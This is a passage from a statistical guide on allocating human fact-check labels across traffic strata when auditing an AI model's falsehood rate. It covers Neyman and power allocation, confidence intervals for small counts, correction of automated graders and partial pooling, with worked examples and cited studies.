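Equal allocation gives each stratum 400 labels, regardless of its traffic or error rate. A compromise replaces the weight in Neyman's formula with its square root, so that n_h is proportional to √W_h × σ_h. This reduces the difference in sample size between large and small strata but doesn't eliminate it.

| Rule | Casual chat | Current events | Medicine | Finance | Law | Standard error of the aggregate | Approximate 95% margin for law |
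|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,600 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.250 points | ±15.6 points |
| Neyman | 1,166 | 353 | 245 | 162 | 74 | 0.216 points | ±8.1 points |
| Square-root compromise | 515 | 440 | 433 | 320 | 291 | 0.272 points | ±4.1 points |
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.304 points | ±3.5 points |

The margin in the last column is 1.96 standard errors of the legal rate. Under proportional allocation, it is larger than the 15% rate itself. Under Neyman's rule, a typical audit could produce an estimate of the legal rate anywhere from 7% to 23%, and 7% is close to the rate for medicine.

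### Why the best rule for the aggregate leaves law short of labels

Neyman's rule gives law 3.7% of the labels, though it has only 1% of the traffic, because its error rate is high. But the formula for V multiplies each stratum's variance by the square of its weight, which is 0.64 for casual chat and 0.0001 for law.

Law would still get a small sample if its falsehood rate were higher. At a rate of 30% instead of 15%, it would get 94 labels, and the most it could get is 102, at a rate of 50%, where σ_h is largest. The small sample therefore follows from the rule's purpose.

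Suppose the developer paid for 326 more legal labels on top of the original 2,000, bringing the total for law to 400. The margin of error for law would shrink from 8.1 points to 3.5, but the standard error of the aggregate would fall only from 0.216 to 0.213, so an auditor who looked only at the aggregate would consider the extra labels wasted.

An auditor can also use Neyman's rule to estimate the severity total as precisely as possible. With the severity scores used earlier, which are highest for medicine, the rule allocates 246, 223, 1,034, 341 and 156 labels. Law gets twice as many as before, but medicine gets more than half of the sample. The scores now affect both how the labels are allocated and how the results are weighted, which is another reason to fix them in advance.

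### Power allocation

Compromises like the square-root rule go back to Michael Bankier, who proposed power allocation in 1988 for surveys that need reliable figures both for a country and for its regions. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, published by Statistics Canada, gives Bankier's formula as

n_h proportional to X_h^q × CV_h

where X_h is a measure of the stratum's size, q is a constant that the designer chooses, and CV_h is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A smaller q reduces the advantage of large strata.

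The square-root rule in the table is a variant of this formula that uses σ_h in place of the coefficient of variation. The difference matters when the rate being estimated is low, because a very low rate is hard to measure in relative terms. The coefficient of variation for a falsehood rate is σ_h / p_h, which is 14.1 in casual chat and 2.4 in law. With traffic as the measure of size and q = 1/2, Bankier's unmodified formula would give casual chat 1,528 labels and law 29, which is close to proportional allocation.

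When the formula includes σ_h, q = 1 gives Neyman's rule and q = 1/2 gives the compromise. At q = 0, law would get 692 labels and casual chat would get 137, and the standard error of the aggregate would be about 0.50 points.

Survey statisticians have found power allocation difficult to improve on for this kind of problem. Molefe (2022) reviews work on designs that minimise a combination of the errors for small areas and for the whole population. The optimal design sometimes gave the smallest areas no sample. Simpler designs that sampled every area were nearly as accurate, and power allocation did particularly well. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* likewise found that a power rule with a well-chosen exponent was simpler than the optimal design and nearly as efficient.

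Statisticians can produce an estimate for an area with no sample by borrowing information from other areas. In an audit, this would mean inferring the falsehood rate in law from the rates in other domains, and the result could be badly wrong. An auditor should therefore sample every stratum, even if the allocation formula assigns some of them no items.

### Minimum sample sizes

The simplest way to protect a rare stratum is to set a minimum number of labels per stratum. The auditor applies Neyman's rule, raises any stratum below the minimum up to it, and divides the remaining labels among the other strata by the same rule. If this pushes another stratum below the minimum, the auditor repeats the step.

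Finance and law both fall below a minimum of 200, so each gets 200 and the other three strata share 1,600. Another simple method is to take a weighted average of the proportional and equal allocations, which *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* credits to Costa, Satorra and Ventura (2004). The second row below weights the two allocations equally.

| Rule | Casual chat | Current events | Medicine | Finance | Law | Standard error of the aggregate | Approximate 95% margin for law |
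|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman with a minimum of 200 | 1,058 | 320 | 222 | 200 | 200 | 0.222 points | ±4.9 points |
| Half proportional, half equal | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 240 | 210 | 0.224 points | ±4.8 points |

Both rules cut the margin of error for law by about 40% compared with Neyman's, while the aggregate estimate loses almost no precision. The half-and-half rule is especially useful for a first audit because it doesn't require guessing the error rates.

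Either seems better than the square-root compromise if law is the main concern. An auditor could give law the 291 labels it gets under the compromise, divide the rest by Neyman's rule, and lower the aggregate's standard error from 0.272 to 0.226. The compromise makes more sense if medicine and finance also need precise rates, since it gives them 433 and 320 labels, respectively.

The minimum should come from the precision that the stratum needs. For a 95% margin of m, the approximate number of labels is

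n_h = 1.96² × p_h(1 − p_h) / m²

A margin of 5 points for law requires 196 labels if the true rate is 15%. The auditor doesn't know the rate yet, so guessing high is safer. If the auditor assumed 6%, the formula would give 87 labels, and the margin would be 7.5 points. Assuming 50% gives 385 labels, which is enough for any true rate.

An auditor who sets a precision target for each stratum and for the aggregate can calculate the smallest sample that meets them all. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) does this with non-linear programming and tests the approach on Statistics Canada's monthly retail survey. If the example assistant's auditor wants margins of 5 points for law, 3 points for each of the other strata and 0.5 points for the aggregate, about 1,590 of the 2,000 budgeted labels would be enough.

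The retail study sets its targets as coefficients of variation, which would be a mistake here for the same reason as in Bankier's formula. Requiring every stratum's standard error to be at most 20% of its rate would take about 4,975 labels in casual chat and 142 in law, so the auditor would spend most of the money finding out whether the casual chat rate is 0.4% or 0.6%.

Some strata also have a maximum sample size. If the auditor has sorted only 25,000 queries, about 250 legal responses are available to check, too few for equal allocation. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2023) gives a version of Neyman's rule that handles minimum and maximum sizes together.

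The formulas rarely produce whole numbers, and rounding their results does not always give the best whole-number allocation. *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification* shows how to find that allocation, even with minimum and maximum sample sizes for the strata, and mentions a US Census Bureau survey with 391 strata as an application. With five strata and 2,000 labels, using ordinary rounding instead makes no practical difference.

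### When some labels cost more

A volunteer can check a claim about a film's release date, but a lawyer may have to check a claim about an appeal deadline. If a label in stratum h costs c_h, the auditor should compare strata by how much each dollar lowers the variance. The same argument that led to Neyman's rule then gives

n_h proportional to W_h σ_h / √c_h

Suppose a label costs $4 in casual chat, $9 in current events, $25 in medicine and finance, and $100 in law. The 2,000 labels in Neyman's allocation would cost $25,416. Under the cost-based rule, the same money pays for about 2,404 labels in casual chat, 484 in current events, 202 in medicine, 134 in finance, and 30 in law. The standard error of the aggregate falls from 0.216 to 0.187 points, but the margin of error for law widens from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

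High-stakes strata often need expert fact-checkers, so taking costs into account tends to worsen the shortage of labels in those strata. At these prices, a minimum of 200 legal labels would use $20,000 of the budget, and the standard error of the aggregate would rise to 0.36 points even if the auditor spent the rest as efficiently as possible. The minimum may still be worthwhile, because an aggregate with a margin of 0.7 points is precise enough for many purposes and the developer can see what it costs to measure the legal rate. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (2016), also from the Census Bureau, gives methods for finding whole-number allocations under a fixed budget and the smallest sample that reaches a required precision.

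### The danger of small pilots

Neyman's rule requires each stratum's standard deviation, which depends on the falsehood rate that the audit is supposed to measure. One solution is to make rough estimates from a small pilot sample. These estimates are unreliable when falsehoods are rare, and their errors can lead to a very bad allocation.

Suppose the auditor starts with a pilot of 20 labels in each stratum. Medicine has a falsehood rate of 6%, so there is a 29% chance (0.94²⁰) that the pilot finds no medical falsehoods. If it finds none, medicine's estimated standard deviation is zero, and a naive Neyman rule gives medicine no further labels, although it would get 245 based on the true rates.

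| Stratum | Chance that 20 pilot labels include no falsehoods |
|---|---|
| Casual chat | 90% |
| Current events | 54% |
| Medicine | 29% |
| Finance | 44% |
| Law | 4% |

The pilot has a 98% chance of finding no falsehoods in at least one of the five strata. Casual chat, which has 80% of the traffic, is the most likely to show none. If the pilot does find one falsehood in casual chat, the estimated rate there is 5%, ten times the true rate, and casual chat gets about 80% of the labels, assuming the other estimates are accurate.

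A larger pilot helps with medicine, where 49 labels would bring the chance of finding no falsehoods below 5%. Casual chat would need 598 labels to reach the same level, almost a third of the budget.

The final estimate can also be wrong on average. Suppose the rule gives medicine 245 more labels if the pilot finds a medical falsehood and none if it doesn't, and the auditor pools all the labels at the end. When the pilot finds nothing, the estimate stays at 0%. When it finds something, the new labels correct any overestimate. The estimated medical rate would average about 4.4% over many audits, below the true 6%. Neyman's guarantee of a correct average doesn't cover this case, because the pilot's results affect how much weight the pilot gets in the final estimate.

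There are several remedies, and they work well together:

- Set a minimum for every stratum, so that an empty pilot can never end the search.
- Use rates from the last audit, or cautious guesses, instead of a pilot. Rough figures are good enough, since doubling the medical rate from 6% to 12% raises its standard deviation by only 37%.
- Add one falsehood and one correct response to each stratum's pilot results before calculating the standard deviation. A stratum with no falsehoods in 20 labels then counts as having a rate of 4.5%.
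- Average the pilot's allocation with one fixed in advance.

Adding imaginary responses to the pilot results keeps a stratum from getting no labels just because the pilot found no falsehoods there, but law still needs a minimum number of labels. If the pilot found no falsehoods in casual chat, one each in current events, medicine and finance, and three in law, the adjusted rule would divide 2,000 labels into roughly 1,480 for casual chat, 255 for current events, 128 for medicine, 102 for finance and 34 for law. Casual chat gets so many because its adjusted rate is far too high.

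### Tests on image classifiers

The formulas assume that the auditor knows the standard deviations. Researchers have tested what happens when the auditor has to predict them instead. They take data that people have fully labeled, hide the labels, and check how close each sampling method comes to the known answer. They usually stratify by how likely the model is to be right, rather than by domain.

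In the main early study of this kind, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of an image classifier on a range of tasks, using ten strata based mostly on predicted accuracy. In theory, Neyman allocation is at least as precise as proportional allocation, which is at least as precise as simple random sampling. In the experiments, proportional allocation was about ten times as efficient as simple random sampling on some tasks, no better on others, and never worse.

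Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one set of photographs, the classifier was very confident about a group of images but its accuracy on them varied considerably, so the rule assigned that group too few labels. When Fogliato and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions and adjusted them to match observed accuracy, Neyman allocation consistently matched or beat simple random sampling. They recommend proportional allocation as the default and advise caution with Neyman's rule when new data may differ from the data behind the predictions. That caution applies to an auditor who uses an old model's error rates to allocate labels for a new model.

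### Tests on language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, used a small model to predict where a larger one would err. The small model answered each question ten times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Questions on which all ten agreed formed one stratum, and the rest formed four strata of equal size. Each stratum's labels were proportional to

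N_h × (√(a_h(1 − a_h)) + 0.75)

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and a_h is the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one.

The added 0.75 keeps a stratum with nearly perfect agreement from getting almost no labels. It also keeps the rule fairly close to proportional allocation. Since the square root is at most 0.5, no stratum's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, apart from the effects of rounding and minimum sizes.

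With 70 labels, the method lowered the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling, equivalent to a 15% smaller typical error. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to match the precision of simple random sampling, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark of academic questions, the researchers also compared five ways of dividing the labels among the same strata.

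| Allocation rule | Mean squared error, relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

These are averages over budgets of 50 to 800 labels. At 100 labels, the approximate rule had a relative error of 80.7% and the supposedly optimal one 85.7%. A rule based on guesses shouldn't beat the optimum by that much, so differences of a few points at a single budget probably reflect chance in the simulations. The overall pattern is more convincing and agrees with the theory that stratifying helps a little and knowing where the labels vary helps more.

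All the questions had answers that software could check, such as multiple-choice options. An audit of ordinary conversations has no answer key and relies on fact-checkers, whose differing judgments could hide gains of this size.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show how much can go wrong when dividing a sample among strata. Their October 2026 study includes 19 question-answering systems that each answered the same 1,000 questions. People had judged whether the evidence a system cited supported each answer, and an automatic scorer had rated the same thing. For each system, the researchers grouped the answers into ten strata by automatic score and divided 250 human labels among them, either in proportion to stratum size or according to the variation that the scores predicted.

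The score-based allocation had a lower mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, and the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, the five strata with the lowest scores contained no variation, so the rule could safely move labels elsewhere. In the worst case, the scores put the probability of support near 1 for answers in the top stratum, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to five. But people found support for only 77% of those answers.

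As with the empty pilot, an apparently safe stratum loses the labels that would have revealed its errors. In 27 tests, some of them on human preference data, making the scorer's predictions more confident increased the error in 26, while making them less confident reduced it in 20. Auditors who use automatic scores should therefore treat them as less certain than they look.

The researchers also tested using 50 of the 250 labels as a pilot. When they combined the pilot with the later labels without introducing bias, allocations learned from the pilot beat proportional sampling for at most one of the 19 systems. When they simply pooled all the labels, the learned allocations beat it for 14 systems, but pooling introduced a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points. With pooling, an allocation based on the scores alone beat the learned one for every system.

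Averaging the learned and score-based allocations worked better. It had a lower mean squared error than the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on human preferences. However, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time with averaging, and 75% to 91% without it. An audit that learns its allocation from a pilot can therefore produce a good estimate with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

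More precise estimates for individual systems did not always make it easier to pick the best one. With 100 labels per system, the wrong system came out best in 14.2% of trials under score-based allocation, compared with 10.1% under proportional allocation. A buyer choosing between assistants should ask for a sample designed for that comparison.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten strata based on score, allocating labels in proportion to each stratum's size, and taking a weighted average of the human labels. They were estimating a single average for each system, so their advice applies more naturally within a domain, once the auditor has decided how many labels that domain needs. It does not mean that law should get only 1% of an audit's labels.

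Suppose law gets 200 labels and an automated grader flags 20% of legal responses as suspicious. If 55% of the flagged responses and 5% of the others contain a falsehood, the legal rate is still 15%. Taking 40 labels from the flagged group and 160 from the rest would cut the margin of error for law from 4.9 to 4.1 percentage points, the same reduction as adding 91 labels to a simple random sample. Here the grader's flags are used only to divide the sample; combining its verdicts with the human labels is a separate step. If the flags were worthless, the two groups would have the same rate, and proportional allocation would be about as precise as a simple random sample.

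Very small strata would undo this benefit. In one of the study's data sets, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 of them with two labels each, and using 20 strata instead gave a more accurate average. A standard error calculated from two labels is very unreliable.

### Checking an allocation

A reviewer should ask for the number of labels in every stratum, including any from a pilot, and calculate each stratum's margin of error. Label counts that closely match the strata's shares of traffic suggest that the auditor planned only for the aggregate estimate. The same is usually true when a report uses the phrase "optimal allocation", so the reviewer should ask which estimate the allocation was optimal for.

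The estimate can also be biased if the auditor decides when to stop after seeing some of the labels. Suppose the auditor checks 20 legal responses and plans to check more only if the result looks bad. If the stratum's true rate is 15%, there is a 40% chance that the first 20 include two falsehoods or fewer, and the audit would then report a rate of 10% or less. The auditor can prevent this by setting the allocation in writing before labeling any responses. If the auditor added labels later, the reviewer should ask for the stratum's rate before and after the addition, and for the rule that triggered it.

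## Estimating each stratum's rate from few labels

When the fact-checkers have finished, the auditor has two counts for each stratum: the number of responses they checked, n_h, and the number in which they found a falsehood, x_h. The estimated stratum rate is

p̂_h = x_h / n_h

where the hat marks an estimate. The harder task is to work out how far the true rate could be from this estimate, because rare strata often have few labels.

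### From stratum rates to the aggregate

The estimated aggregate is the weighted average of the estimated stratum rates, and its estimated variance follows from theirs:

P̂ = Σ W_h × p̂_h

v = Σ W_h² × p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / (n_h − 1)

The variance formula is the one used to plan the sample, except that it uses estimated rates instead of true ones and divides by n_h − 1 instead of n_h. The smaller divisor corrects a small bias that comes from estimating the rate and its spread from the same labels.

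Suppose the example assistant's auditor gives each stratum 400 labels and finds exactly the expected number of falsehoods.

| Stratum | Labels | Falsehoods found | Responses that each label represents, per 100,000 | Estimated responses with a falsehood, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 400 | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Current events | 400 | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| Medicine | 400 | 24 | 12.5 | 300 |
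| Finance | 400 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Law | 400 | 60 | 2.5 | 150 |
| All queries | 2,000 | 114 | | 1,310 |

Dividing 114 by 2,000 gives 5.7% instead of 1.31% because it counts every label equally, even though a casual label represents 200 responses and a legal one only 2.5. With 20,000 labels divided equally, the unweighted figure would still be about 5.7%, and its narrower confidence interval would be more misleading.

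The same rule applies within a stratum. The automated grader described earlier flags 20% of legal responses, and the falsehood rate is 55% among flagged responses and 5% among the rest. An auditor who checks 100 from each group will find about 60 falsehoods in 200 responses, or 30%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of legal responses gives the correct 15%.

These formulas treat the labels as a sample from an unlimited supply of responses. To estimate the rate only for responses the assistant has already given, the auditor can multiply each stratum's variance by 1 − n_h/N_h, where N_h is the total number of responses in the stratum. Liu, Zou and colleagues include this factor because they estimate averages for a fixed set of answers. If the auditor checks 400 of 1,000 legal responses, the factor reduces the margin of error for law from 3.5 to 2.7 points. An audit meant to predict next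 month's falsehood rate should omit the factor.

### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate, estimated as p̂ from n labels, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It treats the error in p̂ as normally distributed, which is a good approximation only when the sample is large. The table compares this interval with three alternatives for cases where the auditor checks 20 legal responses and finds either three falsehoods or none.

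| Method | 3 falsehoods in 20 | 0 falsehoods in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.6% to 30.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 5.2% to 36.0% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 3.2% to 37.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 5.4% to 36.3% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The normal interval includes impossible negative rates in the first case. In the second case it has zero width, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the assistant never errs on law.

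The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the estimate. It contains every p for which p̂ is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The exact interval uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. If the true rate were 3.2%, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or more falsehoods in 20, and if it were 37.9%, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, so the interval runs from 3.2% to 37.9%.

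*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as stated at every size, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. The paper recommends the Wilson or Bayesian method.

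The simulated rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Falsehood rates are usually near zero, where the normal interval is less reliable. With 20 labels and a true rate of 15%, the normal interval contains the true rate only 82% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 98% of the time. The exact interval may still be the better choice for a high-stakes stratum, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The choice matters less as the sample grows. With 30 falsehoods in 200 labels, all four intervals start at 10% or 11% and end at 20% or 21%.

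Labels from the same conversation may not be independent, because the assistant may repeat a mistake. Suppose 200 legal labels come in pairs from 100 conversations, and the correlation between the two labels in a pair is 0.5. The variance of the estimated rate is 1.5 times what it would be with independent labels, so the 200 labels give about as much information as 133 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for such clusters also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

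### When no falsehoods turn up

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent responses contain no falsehoods is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%, which is approximately 3/n. After 20 correct legal answers, the upper bound is still about 14%. The figures in the table above are slightly higher because those intervals are two-sided.

Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% takes 299 responses without a falsehood, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5% and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over. If the sample includes one falsehood, the required number rises to 473. The auditor has to choose between these plans beforehand, because adding labels only after finding a falsehood gives a second chance to pass, which lowers the true confidence level below 95%.

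A stratum can easily miss this standard even if its true rate is below 1%. The example assistant states falsehoods in 0.5% of casual chat responses, but the chance of finding none in 299 of them is only 22%.

A sample with no falsehoods can also distort the aggregate estimate. There is a 13% chance that 400 casual labels include none. If that happens and the other four strata give their expected counts, the estimated aggregate is 0.91%, with an interval of 0.69% to 1.13%, which excludes the true 1.31%. The interval is too narrow because the variance formula assigns no uncertainty to the casual stratum, which has 80% of the weight.

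One remedy is to build the aggregate's interval from the strata's Wilson intervals. If u_h is the upper limit for stratum h, the upper limit for the aggregate is

P̂ + √(Σ W_h² × (u_h − p̂_h)²)

The lower limit uses the strata's lower limits in the same way. In this example the interval becomes 0.74% to 1.72%, which includes the true rate. If a stratum has a large weight and no labeled falsehoods, a reviewer should check whether the aggregate's interval accounts for the uncertainty in that stratum's rate.

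### Correcting an automated grader

An automated grader can judge thousands of responses for the price of a few expert labels, but its verdicts may be wrong in a consistent direction. Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure and remove that bias. In the stratified version, the auditor does this separately in each stratum:

1. Run the grader on a large random sample of the stratum's responses and record the share it flags.
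2. Have people check a smaller random sample of the same stratum, and compare their labels with the grader's verdicts.
3. Subtract the grader's average error from the share it flagged.
4. Multiply each corrected rate by the stratum's weight and add up the results.

Suppose the auditor runs the grader from the earlier example on 20,000 legal responses and it flags 20%. Fact-checkers check 200 of the 20,000 and find falsehoods in 33, or 16.5%, while the grader flagged 44 of the same 200, or 22%. The grader therefore overstated the rate by 5.5 points on the sample, and the corrected estimate for all 20,000 is 20% − 5.5% = 14.5%.

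This correction can add as much noise as it removes if the grader is poor. A tuning number, λ, controls how much the estimate relies on the grader:

p̂_h = (share of human labels that are falsehoods) + λ_h × (share flagged in the large sample − share flagged among the human-labelled responses)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it uses the full correction. The best λ is approximately the covariance between the human and automated verdicts divided by the variance of the automated ones, which is 0.5 for this grader. The estimate is then 16.5% + 0.5 × (20% − 22%) = 15.5%. The 200 labeled responses happened to include too many flagged ones, and the correction partly adjusts for this.

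The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(y − λf) / n_h + λ² × Var(f) / N_h

where y is the human verdict and f the automated one (each 1 for a falsehood and 0 otherwise), n_h is the number of human labels and N_h is now the number of automated grades. With λ = 0.5, the margin of error for law falls from 4.9 to 4.1 points. With λ = 1, it doesn't fall at all.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the stratified version. In simulations with two equally large strata, the stratified method did no better than the unstratified one when the grader behaved the same way in both. When the grader's bias or noise differed between strata, the stratified method was much more precise, while the unstratified one was barely better than using human labels alone.

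They also tested it on human judgments of 2,727 summaries, 1,000 answers with cited sources, and 16,743 photographs of galaxies. They hid most of the human labels, divided each collection into ten strata by the grader's score, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. The correction alone narrowed confidence intervals by up to about 10% for the summaries, 20% for the answers and 25% for the galaxies, and stratifying as well raised these reductions to about 20%, 30% and 35%. For the summaries, 300 human labels with the grader gave about the same precision as 600 without it.

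These strata were groups with similar scores, so the results don't show how much an auditor would gain by correcting the grader separately in medicine and law. Fisch and colleagues also note that the method guarantees its confidence level only for large samples, which is a serious limitation for a stratum with 20 labels.

The gain also overlaps with the gain from using the grader to divide the sample. In data on human preferences, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that several fitted corrections reduced the mean squared error by 4% to 38% without stratification by score. With ten score strata, even the best possible linear correction reduced it by only 1% to 3.5%. In the legal example, dividing the 200 labels between flagged and unflagged responses also cuts the margin to 4.1 points, and a further correction would add nothing because the grader's verdict is the same for every response within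 each group.

### One correction for all strata

If an auditor with few legal labels measures the grader's error across all strata and applies one correction everywhere, the estimate for law can still be far off. Suppose a different grader overstates the falsehood rate by 0.2 points in every stratum except law, where it accepts most of the assistant's mistakes and flags only 6% of responses, 9 points below the true rate. Law makes up 1% of traffic, so across all traffic the grader overstates the rate by 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 9, or about 0.11 points.

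| Stratum | Share the grader flags | After one correction for all strata | After a separate correction for each stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Current events | 3.2% | 3.1% | 3% |
| Medicine | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6% |
| Finance | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4% |
| Law | 6.0% | 5.9% | 15% |
| All queries | 1.42% | 1.31% | 1.31% |

With the single correction, the aggregate is exactly right, but law appears slightly safer than medicine. If the auditor had also based that correction on the unweighted average error from an equal number of labels per stratum, it would have added 1.6 points and brought the aggregate to 3.1%, more than twice the true rate.

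The correction can differ between strata even if the grader is equally accurate in all of them. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect hallucinations in Korean financial conversations, half of which had a hallucination deliberately inserted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, catching 83.9% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagging about 11% of the faithful answers. A grader with these error rates would flag 11.5% of the example assistant's casual responses and 22% of its legal ones. It would overstate the falsehood rate by 11 percentage points in casual chat but by 7 in law, because a stratum with fewer falsehoods has more correct answers to flag by mistake.

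The auditor can safely use the same λ in every stratum, but not the same correction. The estimate stays right on average whatever value the auditor fixes for λ, and a poor choice only makes it less precise. Sharing λ can help when labels are scarce. In the preference data, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that fitting a separate λ in each of ten score strata raised the mean squared error by 3% to 9% compared with using no correction.

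Correcting each stratum separately still requires enough human labels in each one. With only 20 legal labels, the estimate of the lenient grader's error in law would have a margin of error of about 14 points. A reviewer should ask for the grader's error in each stratum and the number of human labels behind it. An overall agreement figure is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy in law if most of the comparisons come from casual chat.

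### How many human labels a grader saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such an audit. The auditor first calculates n*, the number of labels needed without a grader. If ρ is the correlation between the human ratings and those predicted from the grader's, and N is the number of automated grades, rearranging the formula gives the number of human labels needed for the same precision:

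n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, then 2,000 automated grades reduce the number of human labels needed to 65. More grades help little, because that number can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If ρ² is only 0.1 and n* is 100, doubling the automated grades from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed only from 95 to 92.

For the legal grader in the earlier example, ρ² is 0.31. Reaching a 5-point margin for law would take 196 human labels alone, or 135 combined with 20,000 automated grades. This is a useful saving at $100 a label, but law still needs far more than the 20 labels it would get in proportion to its traffic.

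The auditor has to estimate ρ² before the audit, usually from a pilot, and an estimate that is too high can make the audit much less precise than planned. Suppose the auditor wants the precision of 200 human labels, assumes that ρ² is 0.7, and buys 65 human labels and 2,000 automated grades. If ρ² is really 0.31, the result is only as precise as 93 human labels would have been.

Kim also considers two strata of 500 responses each in which the grader's quality differs, with ρ² equal to 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human labels takes at least 94 human checks, 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second. Checking the same share of both would take about 101. In Kim's comparisons, varying the share saved at most 12.9% of the checks, when ρ² was 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

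These savings apply to the overall average. An auditor who needs a rate for law should apply the formula within law, using a ρ² measured on legal responses. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects (1 is perfect agreement), so a ρ² from another stratum could be far off.

### Borrowing information from other strata

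Partial pooling moves each stratum's estimate towards the average of all strata to make better use of few labels. Survey statisticians developed methods of this kind, called small area estimation, for places with few respondents. Many of these use hierarchical models, which treat the true stratum rates as draws from a common distribution.

The basic formula, which *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives for subgroups of people, is

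pooled estimate = m + γ_h × (p̂_h − m), with γ_h = τ² / (τ² + v_h)

Here m is the average stratum rate, τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across strata, and v_h is the sampling variance of p̂_h. With many labels, v_h is small and γ_h is near 1, so the estimate stays close to p̂_h. With few labels, γ_h is near 0 and the estimate is close to m.

The example assistant's stratum rates average 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the auditor finds three falsehoods in 20 legal responses, γ is 0.33 and the pooled estimate is 8.7% instead of 15%. With 60 falsehoods in 400 responses, the pooled estimate would be 14.1%.

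Pooling reduces the typical error. Over many audits with 20 legal labels, the unpooled rate would typically miss the true 15% by 8.0 points, and the pooled rate by 6.8. But the unpooled rate would average 15%, while the pooled rate would average 8.7%. For a high-stakes stratum, a consistent understatement seems worse than a slightly larger error that could go either way.

The pull can be much stronger, because the auditor also has to estimate m and τ. Suppose the auditor estimates them from the other four strata, whose rates average 3.4% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The pooled estimate for law is then 4.3%, below the rate for medicine, with a 95% interval that ends at 8.6%. By using this model, the auditor in effect assumes that no stratum differs much from the rest, when the audit was supposed to find out whether any does.

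Lei and Si (2025), in *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion*, explain that intervals from a hierarchical model can contain the true rate more often than stated in groups near the average and less often in groups far from it. In one calculation with a model centred on 50%, the 95% intervals reached their stated level only for true rates between roughly 24% and 75%. Lei and Si adapted a method that builds each group's interval around that group's own unpooled rate and uses the other groups to shape the interval. This improved coverage but made the intervals wider.

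*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a more selective kind of pooling. It shares information between subdomains, such as coding in Python and in C++, but treats broad domains such as law and coding as independent. It also uses a range of starting assumptions, to show how much the result depends on them. Under this approach, results from casual chat could not lower the estimated falsehood rate for law. An unusually bad area within law could still look better than it is, because its estimate would move towards those for other legal questions.

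Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine pooling with a correction like the one for automated graders. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from 932 of 9,324 benchmark questions, about 27 per type, using predictions based on older models' results on the same questions. They knew phi-4's result on every question, so they could measure the error of each method.

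| Method | Typical error, weak predictor | Typical error, strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled results alone | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 10.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 points | 7.4 points |
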